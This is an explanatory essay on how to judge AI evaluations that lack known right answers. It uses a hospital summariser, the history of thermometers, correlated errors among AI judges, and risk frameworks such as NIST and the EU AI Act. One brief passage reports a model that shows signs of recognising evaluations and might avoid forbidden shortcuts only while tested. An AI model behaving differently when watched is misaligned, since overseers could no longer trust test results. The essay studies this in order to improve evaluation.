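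The number of disengagements, when a safety driver takes over from a self-driving system, is an unreliable measure of danger. A company that tells its drivers to take over at the slightest doubt will report more disengagements than a reckless one, and may well be safer. Counts of reported hospital errors have the same weakness, because they partly depend on how willing staff are to report them.

Raw counts also ignore how often something could have gone wrong. In an invented example, one company reports 40 disengagements in 200,000 miles and another reports 10 in 20,000. The second company has fewer disengagements, but its rate is two and a half times as high. US federal crash reports have this problem because they list crashes without the miles driven. Even rates may mislead if one company drives on wide suburban roads and the other in a crowded city centre. Similarly, a clinic that treats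 mostly healthy young people will miss few allergies whichever summariser it uses.

Differences in how organisations collect data can look like differences between systems. Some companies learn of more crashes than others because their cars send back more information, and several reports may describe the same crash. If the hospital starts using the summariser in the same month that it hires a pharmacist to look for missed allergies, the log will probably show more missed allergies even if doctors miss fewer.

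Lin and colleagues cite a better comparison, a study of 7.14 million miles that Waymo's cars drove without a human driver, which compared their crashes with benchmarks for human drivers. The study accounts for mileage, but its conclusion still depends on whether the benchmarks fit the same roads and conditions. The figures also came from Waymo, which has an interest in the result, though outsiders had no other source for the mileage. The distance is also too short to compare deaths. The United States has a little over one road death per 100 million miles driven, so human drivers would probably have had none over 7.14 million miles either.

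Lin and colleagues propose an "evaluation contract", in which evaluators state their assumptions before they interpret the records. The contract specifies the ability being measured, the outcome, the opportunities for that outcome, the conditions of use, how the data arose, and what the system is being compared with. They have not tested the proposal on new data, and a contract can't supply a denominator that nobody recorded. But it would require the hospital to check whether it counted the same things in both years before comparing this year's log with last year's.

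### Models and doctors that notice the test

A test result may also fail to hold in use because the model can tell a test from real use. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, from November 2026, describes more signs than before that the model knew it was being evaluated. Such a model might avoid a forbidden shortcut in a test but take it in real use. A model can also recognise a test without behaving differently in it, so evaluators have to compare its behaviour in tests it recognises with its behaviour in similar situations that it takes to be real.

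Randomised trials in ordinary use have an advantage over the hospital's tests with planted allergies, because the summariser receives real records in the usual way, with little to indicate that it is being tested.

The doctors, however, know they are in a trial, and may read more carefully because somebody is counting their mistakes. If doctors in both groups do this, the comparison is still fair, but the summary's benefit may be larger or smaller a year later, when nobody is counting mistakes. The hospital could find out by withholding the summary from a small random share of appointments after the trial, if its doctors are still willing to work without one.

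## Can a measure be trusted without known right answers?

To count the allergies that doctors missed in a trial, the hospital has other doctors read the records, but they can miss allergies too. It has the same problem with an AI grader, because it corrects the grader with doctors' verdicts that may be wrong. People show that a measure works by comparing its readings with the right ones, but if they already had the right ones, they wouldn't need the measure.

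Much of the disagreement about how to judge AI results is about where to break this circle. Some people trust the experts' verdict, some check results against a rule that every right answer must obey, and others look at what later happens to patients. Each approach has to assume something that the measurements alone can't confirm.

In the 1980s the sociologist Harry Collins called a version of this circle the "experimenter's regress". In 1969 the physicist Joseph Weber announced that large aluminium bars had picked up gravitational waves, ripples in space from distant events. Other physicists built similar detectors and found nothing. To know whose detector worked, they had to know whether there were waves to detect, and to know that, they needed a detector that worked. Nearly all of them eventually rejected Weber's result, but Collins argued that the experiments alone had not forced them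 to.

The philosopher Allan Franklin replied that they had good reasons. For example, Weber had found matching signals in his own recordings and another laboratory's, although the two clocks were four hours apart, so the signals couldn't have come from the same wave. A method that finds matching signals where there can't be any is unreliable, whether or not gravitational waves exist.

### Thermometers before there was a standard thermometer

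Scientists who wanted to measure temperature also had no right answers to start from, as the philosopher Hasok Chang describes in *Inventing Temperature* (2004). They had to infer temperature from something visible, such as the height of a column of liquid in a thermometer. But they would have to measure both height and temperature to learn how one depends on the other, and they would already need a thermometer to do that.

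Thermometer makers could agree on 0 for freezing water and 100 for boiling water, but their instruments disagreed in between. According to NYU lecture notes on the book *Inventing Temperature*, when a mercury thermometer read 50, one with alcohol read 44 and one with water read 26. In 1772 Jean-André De Luc tried to find the true value by mixing equal amounts of freezing and boiling water. On his scale, where water boiled at 80, the mixture should have been at 40. Mercury came closest at 38.6, while alcohol read 33.7 and water 19.2, so De Luc favoured mercury. But the mixture is at 40 only if water needs the same amount of heat for every degree. John Dalton denied this, and nobody could check the assumption without a thermometer they already trusted.

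In the 1840s Victor Regnault used a test that needed much less theory. If thermometers of one type disagree with each other in the same conditions, that type can't be accurate. Mercury thermometers failed this test because their readings depended on the glass. When an air thermometer read 350°C, mercury thermometers read 360.5°C with one kind of glass and 354.0°C with another. Air thermometers filled to different densities agreed to within 0.3 degrees up to about 340°C, so Regnault chose air.

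Regnault's test can rule out a measure but can't prove one right. If air expanded unevenly, all air thermometers would be wrong in the same way and would still agree. Two types of thermometer could also both pass and still disagree with each other. The test also assumes that an object has only one temperature at a time. That seems safe for temperature, but the same summary can be useful to a general practitioner but not to a cardiologist. The hospital can therefore run the test on "useful to a general practitioner", but if it asks only whether a summary is "useful", two panels could disagree without either being wrong.

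### Inferring accuracy from agreement

With some assumptions, people can work out how accurate judges are from how often they agree. Suppose two doctors judge whether summaries are good, each is right with probability *p*, and their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their rate of agreement is

*a* = *p*² + (1 − *p*)².

Solving for *p* gives

*p* = (1 + √(2*a* − 1)) / 2.

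If the doctors agree on 82% of the summaries, each doctor is right (1 + √(2 × 0.82 − 1)) / 2 = 90% of the time. This calculation doesn't require knowing which summaries were good. The equation also has a second solution, 10%, because two doctors who are nearly always wrong also agree with each other, so the hospital has to assume that its doctors do better than chance.

The doctors may not be equally accurate, and then one rate of agreement is not enough to find both accuracies. With three judges it is possible, because for each pair

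2*a*₁₂ − 1 = (2*p*₁ − 1)(2*p*₂ − 1).

Suppose the first judge agrees with the second on 86% of summaries and with the third on 77%, and the second and third agree on 74%. The left-hand sides are 0.72, 0.54 and 0.48. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives (2*p*₁ − 1)² = 0.81, so the first judge is right 95% of the time. The second is right 90% of the time and the third 80%.

In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene developed a general version of this method that lets each judge have a different rate for each kind of mistake. Their procedure starts from something like the majority verdict and estimates how often each judge departs from it. It then re-estimates the answers, giving more weight to the accurate judges, and repeats these steps until the estimates settle.

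In 1980 Siu Hui and Stephen Walter showed how to evaluate two diagnostic tests when neither is a reference standard. Their method uses two groups of patients in which the disease is not equally common. Each group's results provide three independent numbers, and the total of six matches the number of unknowns: each test's sensitivity and specificity, and how common the disease is in each group. The hospital could use this method with two graders and two clinics, provided that each grader makes mistakes at the same rates in both clinics. That is doubtful if one clinic has much longer records.

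### Judges who make the same mistakes

All these calculations assume that the judges' errors are independent. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, point out that the general methods usually need this assumption too, and so break down when AI models share errors. If two judges each have an error rate *e*, and their errors have a correlation *ρ*, both are wrong on a share *e*² + *ρe*(1 − *e*) of the cases. Their rate of agreement is then

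*a* = 1 − 2*e*(1 − *e*)(1 − *ρ*).

The table shows how accurate two judges who agree 82% of the time would be at different correlations.

| Correlation between errors | Accuracy of each judge |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 0.25 | 86% |
| 0.5 | 76% |
| 0.64 | 50% |

Agreement is 82% in every row, so the hospital can't tell from it which row applies. It can only work out an upper limit on the judges' accuracy. By the same reasoning as for the shuffled records, disagreement on 18% of the summaries means that at least 9% of all verdicts are wrong, so the judges' average accuracy is at most 91%.

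AI models share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one leaderboard of four-option questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company shared more errors. So did more accurate models, even those from different companies with different designs. Some of these shared errors may come from tempting wrong options or mistakes in the answer key, but a hospital that relies on agreement between models would be misled in either case.

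Shared errors greatly reduce what a panel is worth. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, for instance whether one contradicts the other. If *k* judges' errors have an average correlation *φ*, the panel is worth about

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*)

independent votes. On the main dataset the correlation was 0.391, so nine judges were worth 2.2 votes, and no number of similar judges would be worth more than 2.6. The panel was right on 72.0% of the items and its best member on 71.8%. Independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. The method of Dawid and Skene, and votes weighted by accuracy, closed at most 11% of such gaps.

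When all nine judges agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, well above the panel's average. But independent judges would have been right 99.99% of the time, so anyone who assumed independence would expect one error in 10,000 unanimous verdicts and get about 900. Kohli took the majority label of 100 people as correct and deliberately included items on which people disagreed, so some of the "errors" may be defensible readings.

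Gorbett and colleagues found that choosing judges from different developers did little to reduce shared errors. They inferred the verdicts of 15 models from their internal activity and measured how often two models accepted the same false claim. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another way of reading the activity, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Much of the overlap comes from each model's own error rate, which does not fall just because the models come from different developers.

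Gorbett and colleagues can prove that two models share some errors without knowing any right answers themselves. They give both models a pair of opposite claims, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If both models accept both claims, they share an error. But if both wrongly accept "larger" and reject "smaller", their verdicts look the same as agreement on the truth. Gorbett and colleagues prove that such verdicts alone can't guarantee any shared error beyond the cases where both models accept both claims. More generally, *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) concludes that judges' scores can't reveal a shared error without outside evidence or further assumptions. *A Closed-Form Estimator and Diagnostic Battery for Anchor-Judge Error Correlation* (2026) describes a method that does model shared error, but it assumes that one common cause accounts for all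 of it, which is doubtful for judges built on the same base model.

Agreement between methods is much stronger evidence when the methods work differently. In the 1780s the potter Josiah Wedgwood measured the heat of kilns by how much pieces of clay shrank, and got temperatures that were far too high. Critics used other methods, such as timing how long a hot object took to cool or measuring how much air expanded. According to the NYU notes, each rival method was as poorly established as Wedgwood's, and their main strength was that they agreed with each other. This was good evidence because there was no reason to expect an error in the law of cooling to match an error in the expansion of air. Agreement between two language models that have learned from much of the same text is weaker evidence, because they may share the same errors.

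To find out whether its judges share errors, the hospital can take a random sample of 50 summaries that all of them accepted and have a doctor check each one against the full record. If the doctor finds no bad summaries, the share of bad ones among all the summaries they unanimously accepted is probably below 6%. If the doctor finds ten, the judges' agreement was misleading. The doctor's findings serve as the known right answers, but the hospital needs them for only 50 summaries.

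### Testing the measure on known cases

Laboratories check a balance by weighing an object of known weight. The hospital can test a grader the same way, on summaries it has deliberately made good or bad. *Known Good, Known Bad* (Lavinda, 2026) proposes a procedure for this. An evaluator takes a case that people have verified and makes copies, each with exactly one fact changed. The AI model assesses each version in a separate conversation, first after a neutral request, then after the user mentions that a teaching assistant thinks something is wrong, and finally after the user asks for a line-by-line check.

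Testing a grader on unaltered summaries is as important as testing it on summaries with planted errors, because a grader that flagged every summary would catch every planted error and still be useless.

Lavinda's demonstration is small, with six conversations about one chemistry experiment and 18 responses from the free version of ChatGPT in July 2026. Lavinda ran each conversation once and was the only person to score the responses, knowing which cases contained errors. The model caught three of the five planted errors at first and all five after the remark about the teaching assistant. A checker that catches 55% of errors would catch all five about one time in 20, so the result is weak evidence of the model's true rate.

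The test does show that identifying an error and correcting it are separate abilities. In one case, Lavinda had changed 2.75 millilitres of an ingredient to 2.75 litres. The model used this figure, concluded that another ingredient must have run out first, and calculated a plausible yield of 51.2%. It later identified the wrong unit but kept the 51.2%, although the correct yield was about 55.5%. In the sound case, the model kept its correct calculation under pressure but raised speculative doubts.

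The approach assumes that the known cases resemble the unknown ones. Weber's critics calibrated their detectors with electrical pulses of known strength, and Weber's detector picked up these pulses less well than theirs did. Weber replied that real gravitational waves might have a different shape from the pulses. The same objection applies to the hospital's planted errors. Suppose the grader catches 36 of 40 planted errors, or 90%, and also finds 18 real errors in the same batch. If it catches 90% of real errors too, there are 20 and it missed two, but if it catches only 45% of them, there are 40 and it missed 22.

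A random sample of real summaries that doctors have checked avoids this assumption, because random selection makes the sample resemble the rest. Correcting a grader's average with human labels relies on such a sample. Dell and Rambachan (2026), in *The Measurement Revolution?*, a review for economists, say that without one, credibility depends on assumptions about how AI models behave across settings. *Ninety-Six Percent Correct* (2026) similarly warns against assuming that a guarantee based on published validation cases holds for new tasks. But bad summaries may be so rare that a random sample contains only a few, and planted errors are then the easier way to learn what a grader misses. The hospital can check whether its planted errors are realistic by comparing how often the grader catches them with how often it catches real errors that doctors find by reading whole records.

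### When the known answer is wrong

Even answers worked out by experts can be wrong. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics. Experts contributed the problems and solutions, and a typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. The best agent, which used GPT-6 Astra, solved 49 of them. Chandra and colleagues at first thought it had failed several more, but when they consulted the experts, they found subtle errors in the original solutions. After the experts corrected these errors, the agent's answers were right.

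If the experts had not looked again, the benchmark would have counted Astra's better physics as a failure, much as faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified rejected working code.

The corrections also show when agreement is strong evidence. Two judges who are both wrong about a pass-or-fail question always give the same wrong answer. With four options, two independent wrong guesses match one time in three. The answers in TheoPhysEval are hard-to-guess numbers, so two independent mistakes would hardly ever produce the same one. When Astra and an expert arrive at the same number, both are very probably right. They could still both be wrong if their mistakes had a common source, which is possible because some of the experts used AI tools to work out their solutions. *PHYRD* (2026), another physics benchmark, also notes that a matching number alone does not show that the reasoning behind it is valid.

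Errors in answer keys and grading can be common. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists review six widely used benchmarks. On the three that draw on public exercises and exams, the physicists examined 152 apparent failures by GPT-5.6 Sol and found that only four were real errors by the model. In the other 148, the question or reference answer was faulty or the grader had rejected a correct answer. One grading program gave no credit for *P*/(3√6) because the key had √6*P*/18, an equal quantity.

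For those three benchmarks and a fourth, the physicists reviewed only the questions on which every attempt by the model had been marked wrong. Such a review can only raise the score, as the FDA warned about re-examining disagreements between diagnostic tests. The review of CMT-Benchmark, a set of 50 problems on the theory of materials, was not limited in this way, so its result is more informative. Experts repaired 29 problems and dropped one, and GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 61.0% to 87.2%.

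When an AI system disagrees with an expert's reference answer, people can sometimes find out which is right by checking the specific point in dispute, rather than relying on the expert's reputation or the system's past score. In a calculation, they can follow both derivations to the first line where they differ and check that line. In a summary, they can look up the disputed fact in the record. Strategic advice may contain no point that can be checked this way, and then the disagreement shows only that the system or the reference may be wrong.

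### Signs of a correct answer

Some researchers look for signs that tend to accompany correct answers instead of checking the answers themselves. They learn these signs from questions with known answers, then use them on questions without. In *A Statistical Measure of Trust in Generative AI*, for example, Ermilova, Yakupova and colleagues (2026) use a small language model's internal state at each token to estimate whether a larger "expert" model would have written the same token. They combine these estimates with the probabilities the small model gave its tokens to get 15 indicators for each answer. They then train a classifier on labelled answers to learn which patterns of indicators go with correct answers.

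Ermilova and colleagues report balanced accuracy, the average of the share of correct answers the classifier recognises as correct and the share of wrong answers it recognises as wrong. Guessing gives 0.5. With all 15 indicators, a simple classifier scored 0.78 on short computer programs, between 0.66 and 0.84 on medical questions, and 0.65 or 0.71 on mathematics, depending on how they labelled the answers. They tested the classifier on answers held back from the same collection it learned from.

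The method is meant for new questions, where it did much worse. When Ermilova and colleagues trained the classifier on one batch of mathematics problems and tested it on the next, it scored 0.52 with one set of labels and 0.50 with the other. They attribute this to a mismatch between the batches. By the second set of labels, 29% of the answers were correct in the first batch and 72% in the next. This is plausible, but a hospital that doesn't know how many of its summaries are right can't tell whether its new batch differs in the same way. One indicator alone scored 0.76 on the new batch with the first set of labels, but nobody could have known to pick it without the labels. In other tests, the classifiers carried over between some models and subjects but not all.

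The "known" answers in mathematics were also in doubt. Two AI labelling methods rated the same 6,845 solutions, and one marked 94% of them correct while the other marked 50%, so at least one method must have been wrong on each of about 3,000 solutions. A classifier trained on such labels learns to predict how an AI model would label a solution, even where that label is wrong.

The method assumes that an indicator means the same thing in the new setting as it did where the answers were known. Other studies suggest that this assumption often fails. Gorbett and colleagues trained a detector to find shared errors among claims that two models accept. On the kinds of claims it had learned from, it ranked a shared error above a correct verdict 82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On unfamiliar datasets, this fell to 64–66%.

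The meaning of a measure can also change from one model to another. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) studied how often a model gives the same answer when asked a question 50 times. Consistency was usually correlated with correctness, but only weakly. When the older model gpt-4.1 gave the same answer to a hard science question at least 80% of the time, that answer was wrong in 48% of cases. For the smaller gpt-4.1-mini, told to reason step by step, the figure was 28%. A hospital that had set its threshold for one model would have to set it again when it switched to another.

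Researchers can check whether an indicator works on new kinds of cases by testing it on labelled cases that differ from the training cases as much as the real ones will. The hospital could train the indicator on short records from one clinic and test it on long records from another. If it still works after several such changes, it deserves some trust when the cases change again. An indicator that works only on cases like those in its training is useful, at best, for deciding which summaries a doctor should read first.

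### Predicting what happens next

Weather forecasters can check their forecasts without a committee's judgment by collecting all the days for which they gave a 70% chance of rain and seeing whether it rained on about 70% of them. Checking against later events can avoid circular reasoning because people observe those events separately from the forecast. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) goes further and treats consistent, predictive results as evidence that the quality being measured is real.

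If a measure predicts well, the hospital may not need to define what it measures. Suppose doctors miss an allergy in 4% of appointments when the grader gave the summary a low score, and in 1% when it gave a high one. The hospital can have a pharmacist check the patients whose summaries scored low, and this will help even if nobody can say what the score measures. This case fits well with Lissitz and Samuelsen's view that a test can be good enough for a decision without a theory behind it.

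It fits less well once somebody tries to change the score. Long records might cause both low scores and missed allergies. If the supplier then improves the scores by making the summaries more fluent, doctors will miss as many allergies as before, and the score will no longer identify the patients at risk. Dell and Rambachan make a similar distinction. If the goal is only to predict, it may not matter that nobody understands how an AI model produces a measure, but it matters to economists who want to interpret how the measure relates to other things.

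Testing a measure by what it predicts still requires deciding which outcome matters. By checking the scores against missed allergies, the hospital has decided that a useful summary is one that prevents them. If it checked the scores against the time doctors spend preparing, a different grader might come out best. The outcome also has to be easy to observe, as rain is. Missed allergies are harder to observe, because an incident log shows only the ones that staff report.

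So the hospital doesn't need a definition if it only wants to predict a particular event and conditions stay the same. It does need one to explain the score, improve the summaries, or apply the score somewhere else. To test whether the score reflects something that matters to patients, the hospital can have the supplier raise the scores of randomly chosen summaries and see whether doctors miss fewer allergies.

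### Correcting a measure by using it

Nobody ever proved that the air thermometer was right. Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* explains that scientists had to judge when the readings agreed well enough to support further work. Chang calls the wider process "epistemic iteration", in which people start with knowledge they have reason to doubt and use it to build something that corrects that knowledge. They first trusted thermometers because the readings roughly matched what felt hot and cold. They later learned from thermometers that touch is misleading, since lukewarm water feels hot to a cold hand.

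Even Regnault used mercury thermometers, which had failed the comparability test, to measure the temperature of the air in the thin tubes of the air thermometer. According to the NYU notes, this was legitimate partly because the tubes held so little air that an error there would hardly change the final reading. An imperfect measure can help build a better one if its errors barely affect the result.

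The hospital can likewise use doctors' verdicts to build a grader. When the grader's verdict differs from a doctor's, a doctor rechecks the record. Sometimes the grader was wrong, and sometimes the doctor had overlooked a letter, so the hospital improves both the grader and the doctors' instructions. Astra's answers led to corrections in the physicists' solutions in much the same way.

But the process can also fail without anyone noticing. If the doctors gradually adopt the grader's habits, the two will increasingly agree while both overlook the same scanned letters. The hospital also needs evidence that neither can influence, such as allergies that someone else has planted in those letters, or a count of the patients who have reactions.

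## How unmeasured validity is treated as a risk

The hospital may have to decide whether to use the summariser before it has such evidence, because counting patients' reactions takes months and the supplier wants an answer now. Meanwhile, the hospital doesn't know how much its own checks miss, and that can harm patients.

The fault may go unseen. Suppose the summariser omits allergies that appear only in scanned letters, and the hospital's AI grader can't read scanned letters either. The grader will pass those summaries however many it reads, and the hospital will first learn of the fault when a patient has a reaction.

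A bad measure can also do more harm than no measure, because people rely on it. In an invented example, 9 of the 300 summaries each day (3%) contain a dangerous mistake. Doctors who don't trust the summaries check them against the record and catch 6 of the 9. Then a faulty test puts the rate at 0.3%, the doctors stop checking, and all 9 mistakes reach patients instead of 3.

Holding back a sound system also does harm. If summaries would reduce missed allergies from 2% to 1.5% of appointments, as the hospital hoped when it planned its trial, they would prevent 1.5 missed allergies a day. If the hospital waited six months for better evidence, or about 125 working days, it would miss about 190 allergies that the summaries could have caught, and staff would not link these to the decision to wait in any incident log.

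### No failures in 1,000 summaries

Suppose the hospital counts a summary as a failure if it contains a mistake or omission that could seriously harm the patient. Its staff check 1,000 randomly chosen summaries and catch no failures. The true failure rate may still be above zero. If the rate is *p* and the check catches every failure, the chance of catching none in *n* summaries is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this chance at 5% gives

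*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. With 1,000 summaries, it gives 0.3%. If the true rate were above 0.3%, fewer than one such test in 20 would find no errors, so the hospital can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.3%. The probability that the rate is below 0.3% would also depend on what the hospital believed before the test, so it may not be 95%.

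If the check catches only a share *s* of the failures, the limit applies to the failures it can catch, so the bound on all failures becomes

*p* < 3/(*s* × *n*).

The table shows how the bound on the failure rate from the same clean test changes with the catch rate, and how many failures a year each bound allows at 300 appointments a day and 250 working days.

| Share of failures the check catches | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a year at that rate |
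|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.3% | 225 |
| 50% | 0.6% | 450 |
| 10% | 3% | 2,250 |
| 1% | 30% | 22,500 |
| Unknown | No useful bound | Anything up to 75,000 |

If the hospital doesn't know its check's catch rate, checking more summaries doesn't help, because clean results give no information about failures the check can't detect. The hospital has to test the check itself, and can use the same rule. If it plants errors in 30 summaries and the check finds all 30, the hospital can be 95% confident that the check misses fewer than 3/30, or 10%, of such errors. The bound on the failure rate is then 0.3%/0.9, or about 0.33%. The 0.3% and 10% limits each have up to a 5% chance of being wrong, so the hospital can be at least 90% confident in the 0.33% bound.

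Planting thirty errors makes an otherwise useless result useful, but only if real failures are no harder to find than planted ones. The hospital can't assume this. The bound also applies only to the version of the summariser that produced the 1,000 summaries.

Even an agreed failure rate can sound harmless or alarming, depending on the event it describes. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) compares the chance that a single interaction with an AI system causes harm with the chance that at least one interaction does so during a year. If one summary in 1,000 fails, a particular patient's summary has a 0.1% chance of failing, while the hospital has a 26% chance of at least one failure today and should expect about 75 in a year.

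### What risk frameworks ask for

*Framing Risk* (2023), the opening chapter of NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, states that being unable to measure a system's risk properly doesn't imply that the risk is either high or low. It also lists reasons why measuring risk is hard, most of which apply to the hospital. The supplier may use different metrics from the hospital's and not disclose them. Experts don't agree on reliable methods, and a metric may be too simple or easy to game. Laboratory results may not hold in a clinic, and a risk that is dormant early on may grow later. A fair comparison also needs a human baseline, which is hard to establish because AI systems do tasks differently from people.

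The framework's Playbook suggests how to document this. NIST's *Measure* recommends that organisations start with the most significant risks and document any risk they will not or cannot measure, with a justification. It also recommends recording the metrics they considered but didn't use, and assessing whether each measurement holds in other contexts. *Framing Risk* recommends tracking emerging risks and considering ways to measure them. The hospital might record that it doesn't know how often summaries omit allergies mentioned in scanned letters, that its grader can't read such letters, and that a pharmacist will check 50 records containing them each month until the hospital finds a better method.

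NIST will update the Playbook after it finishes revising the framework, so these requests may change. NIST doesn't currently say in either document whether the hospital should use the summariser. It lets each organisation decide how much risk to accept, within the law and the rules of its sector. It says that development and use should stop while a system presents an unacceptable risk, for instance when severe harm is already occurring. But an organisation with a poor measure may not know that its system presents such a risk.

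IBM's AI risk atlas treats the choice of metric as a risk of its own, in an entry called *Incorrect risk testing risk for AI*. The entry covers metrics that are badly chosen, measure a risk incompletely, or measure the wrong risk for the context. A hospital that counted false statements but not omissions would have an incomplete metric. IBM warns that people using such metrics will misunderstand the risk and may not act to reduce it. The entry doesn't mention the opposite mistake, in which a faulty metric makes a sound system look dangerous. The cancer-care app's completeness score came close to this, because summaries scored lower if they didn't repeat the patient's name. IBM files the entry under governance and calls the risk non-technical, which makes sense because someone has to decide what to measure before engineers can measure it.

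When nobody can measure how often a system fails, people can still look for conditions that make failure likely. André Steimers and Moritz Schneider proposed a list of these in 2022, which the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Sources of Risk of AI Systems* (2025) summarises. Three of the eight sources of risk concern ethics: fairness, privacy, and the degree of automation and control. The other five affect reliability: the complexity of the task and its surroundings, transparency and explainability, security, hardware, and the maturity of the technology. The list doesn't include poor measurement, but it is useful to someone who has only a poor measure. The hospital can see that its records are long and messy, that the model is new, and that nobody can explain why it leaves things out. It can also see that a doctor still makes every decision, which lowers the risk. These observations don't give the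 hospital a failure rate, but they help it decide what to check first.

Risk scientists can report an estimate together with how much is known about it. Wilson, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation*, distinguish random variation between cases from a lack of knowledge, which further research can reduce. They suggest that evaluators who lack knowledge state a range of probabilities and grade the knowledge behind it as strong, moderate or weak. The hospital might report a failure rate between 0 and 3%, with weak knowledge because nobody has tested the check on real failures. A careful assessment can be graded "weak" because it has little data and still be better than one that uses plenty of data but hides its assumptions.

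Evaluators often don't report how uncertain their results are. Wilson and colleagues reviewed studies of the fairness of AI hiring tools and found that only one of 21 common metrics could quantify probabilistic uncertainty. In 75% of cases, the results included no estimate of how much they might vary.

### Duties under the EU AI Act

Under the EU AI Act, which is binding law, the size of a risk depends on how likely the harm is and how severe it would be. The Act prohibits some uses of AI and sets requirements for systems it classes as high-risk. The record summariser may be high-risk if, for example, it counts as a medical device that an outside body has to assess.

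Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires a risk management system for high-risk AI. The provider must identify and evaluate the risks, reduce them, and make sure that the remaining risk is acceptable. It must also test the system against metrics and thresholds set beforehand, which makes it harder to choose a favorable metric after seeing the results. Article 15 requires appropriate accuracy and robustness, and the provider must state the accuracy level and metrics in the instructions for use. The article also requires the European Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, which implies that many are still missing.

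These duties were originally due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026. The EU amended the Act in July 2026 to simplify how it is applied. The Commission's proposal for that amendment was to postpone the duties until December 2027 at the latest for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, and until August 2028 for AI in products that other safety laws already cover. A buyer should check the amended text for the date that applies to its system.

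A declared metric can still be poor. The supplier could write "92% acceptable" in its instructions and leave the hospital to find out what "acceptable" means. Gasiola and colleagues note that neither the Commission's impact assessment nor its recent guidelines give a specific method for calculating risk. Under Article 6(3), a provider can conclude that a system on the high-risk list poses no significant risk and so avoid the classification. The provider then chooses and applies the method, and benefits if the result is low.

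The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is more explicit about validity. Under its safety and security chapter, developers of the most advanced models should run evaluations that have external validity, internal validity (the result follows from a sound test) and reproducibility. They also have to leave a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable, and the margin should reflect the limits of their assessments. A developer with a weaker test should then need a wider margin, though the code doesn't provide a formula for its size.

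### Neither high nor low

The frameworks mostly leave open who should bear the burden of proof when nobody has measured a risk well. Suppose the hospital's check catches half of all failures, so the test of 1,000 summaries, which found no failures, puts the failure rate below 0.6%. Suppose also that doctors who skim the record without a summary make equally dangerous mistakes in 0.5% of appointments, and assume that doctors with a summary make such mistakes only when the summary fails. Using the summariser may then be safer or more dangerous than skimming the record.

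NIST's approach is to stay neutral about the size of an unmeasured risk and to document that it wasn't measured. The best argument for this is that not knowing a risk is not evidence about its size. Uncertainty can even make harm less likely, as Wilson and colleagues show with an example from hiring. By a common legal standard, a selection process is unfair if one group's selection rate is less than 80% of the highest group's. More variation makes an unfair result more likely for a tool that averages 85%, but less likely for one that averages 75%, because some of its results will be above 80% by chance.

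A neutral record also leaves the decision to those who bear its consequences. A hospital where a pharmacist checks every prescription can reasonably make a different decision about the same summariser than a hospital without one. If the supplier had turned its doubts into a single cautious number, neither hospital could tell how much of it reflected evidence and how much reflected caution.

But the hospital can't be neutral in practice, because its doctors will either get summaries tomorrow or not. If it is neutral in what it reports, it still has to make that decision on some other basis, such as habit or the supplier's deadline. A documented gap can also remain open for years unless somebody has to close it by a certain date.

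### Assuming the worst plausible value

A more cautious hospital would assume a failure rate of 0.6% and, because this is worse than 0.5%, would not use the summariser until the supplier showed otherwise. EU law has long allowed similar caution under the precautionary principle, which justifies preventive measures when the science is uncertain.

Gasiola and colleagues support this position with a strong argument about incentives. If the supplier may use the observed frequency as its estimate, it can test ten summaries, find no failures and report a failure rate of zero. A competitor that tests 10,000 will probably find some failures and report a higher rate. Companies would therefore have a reason to collect as little data as possible. Gasiola and colleagues call such choices "risk hacking".

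Using an upper bound on the failure rate reverses the supplier's incentive, so it now gains from testing more and from showing that its check works. Even if the check catches every failure, ten clean summaries give an upper bound of 26%, while 10,000 would give one of 0.03%. The supplier also knows its system better than the hospital does and can usually test it more cheaply.

The Singapore Consensus, a list of research priorities that AI scientists from many countries drew up in 2025, similarly argues that better measurement reduces the need for large safety margins. The hospital could easily gather the extra evidence. If the next 200 summaries are also clean, the bound falls from 0.6% to 0.5%, and any further clean results would favour the summariser.

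The difficulty is deciding what counts as "plausible". If nobody knows the check's catch rate, the worst possible failure rate is 100%, and no system could pass. The doctors who skim the records couldn't pass either if nobody had measured their mistakes. Somebody has to argue that the check catches at least, say, a tenth of the failures, and whether a system passes then depends mostly on that judgement.

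Cautious estimates also compound when they are multiplied. The hospital might estimate the harm to patients by multiplying the failure rate by the share of failures that doctors overlook and the share of those that injure somebody. If it doubles each figure to be safe, the result is eight times as high. Each doubled figure may be plausible alone, but all three are much less likely to be that high at once. A hospital that assumes the worst about the summariser should also consider the worst that could happen without it. If tired doctors might be making dangerous mistakes in 0.8% of appointments, holding the summariser back is no longer the cautious choice.

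### Acting on the best estimate

The hospital could instead use the most reasonable estimate of the failure rate, which isn't zero. As Gasiola and colleagues explain, a Bayesian starts with a belief about how likely each rate is and updates it with the data, so an event that nobody has observed still gets some probability. If the hospital initially considers every failure rate equally likely, and a check that catches half of all failures finds none in 1,000 summaries, the average failure rate under its updated belief is about 0.2%.

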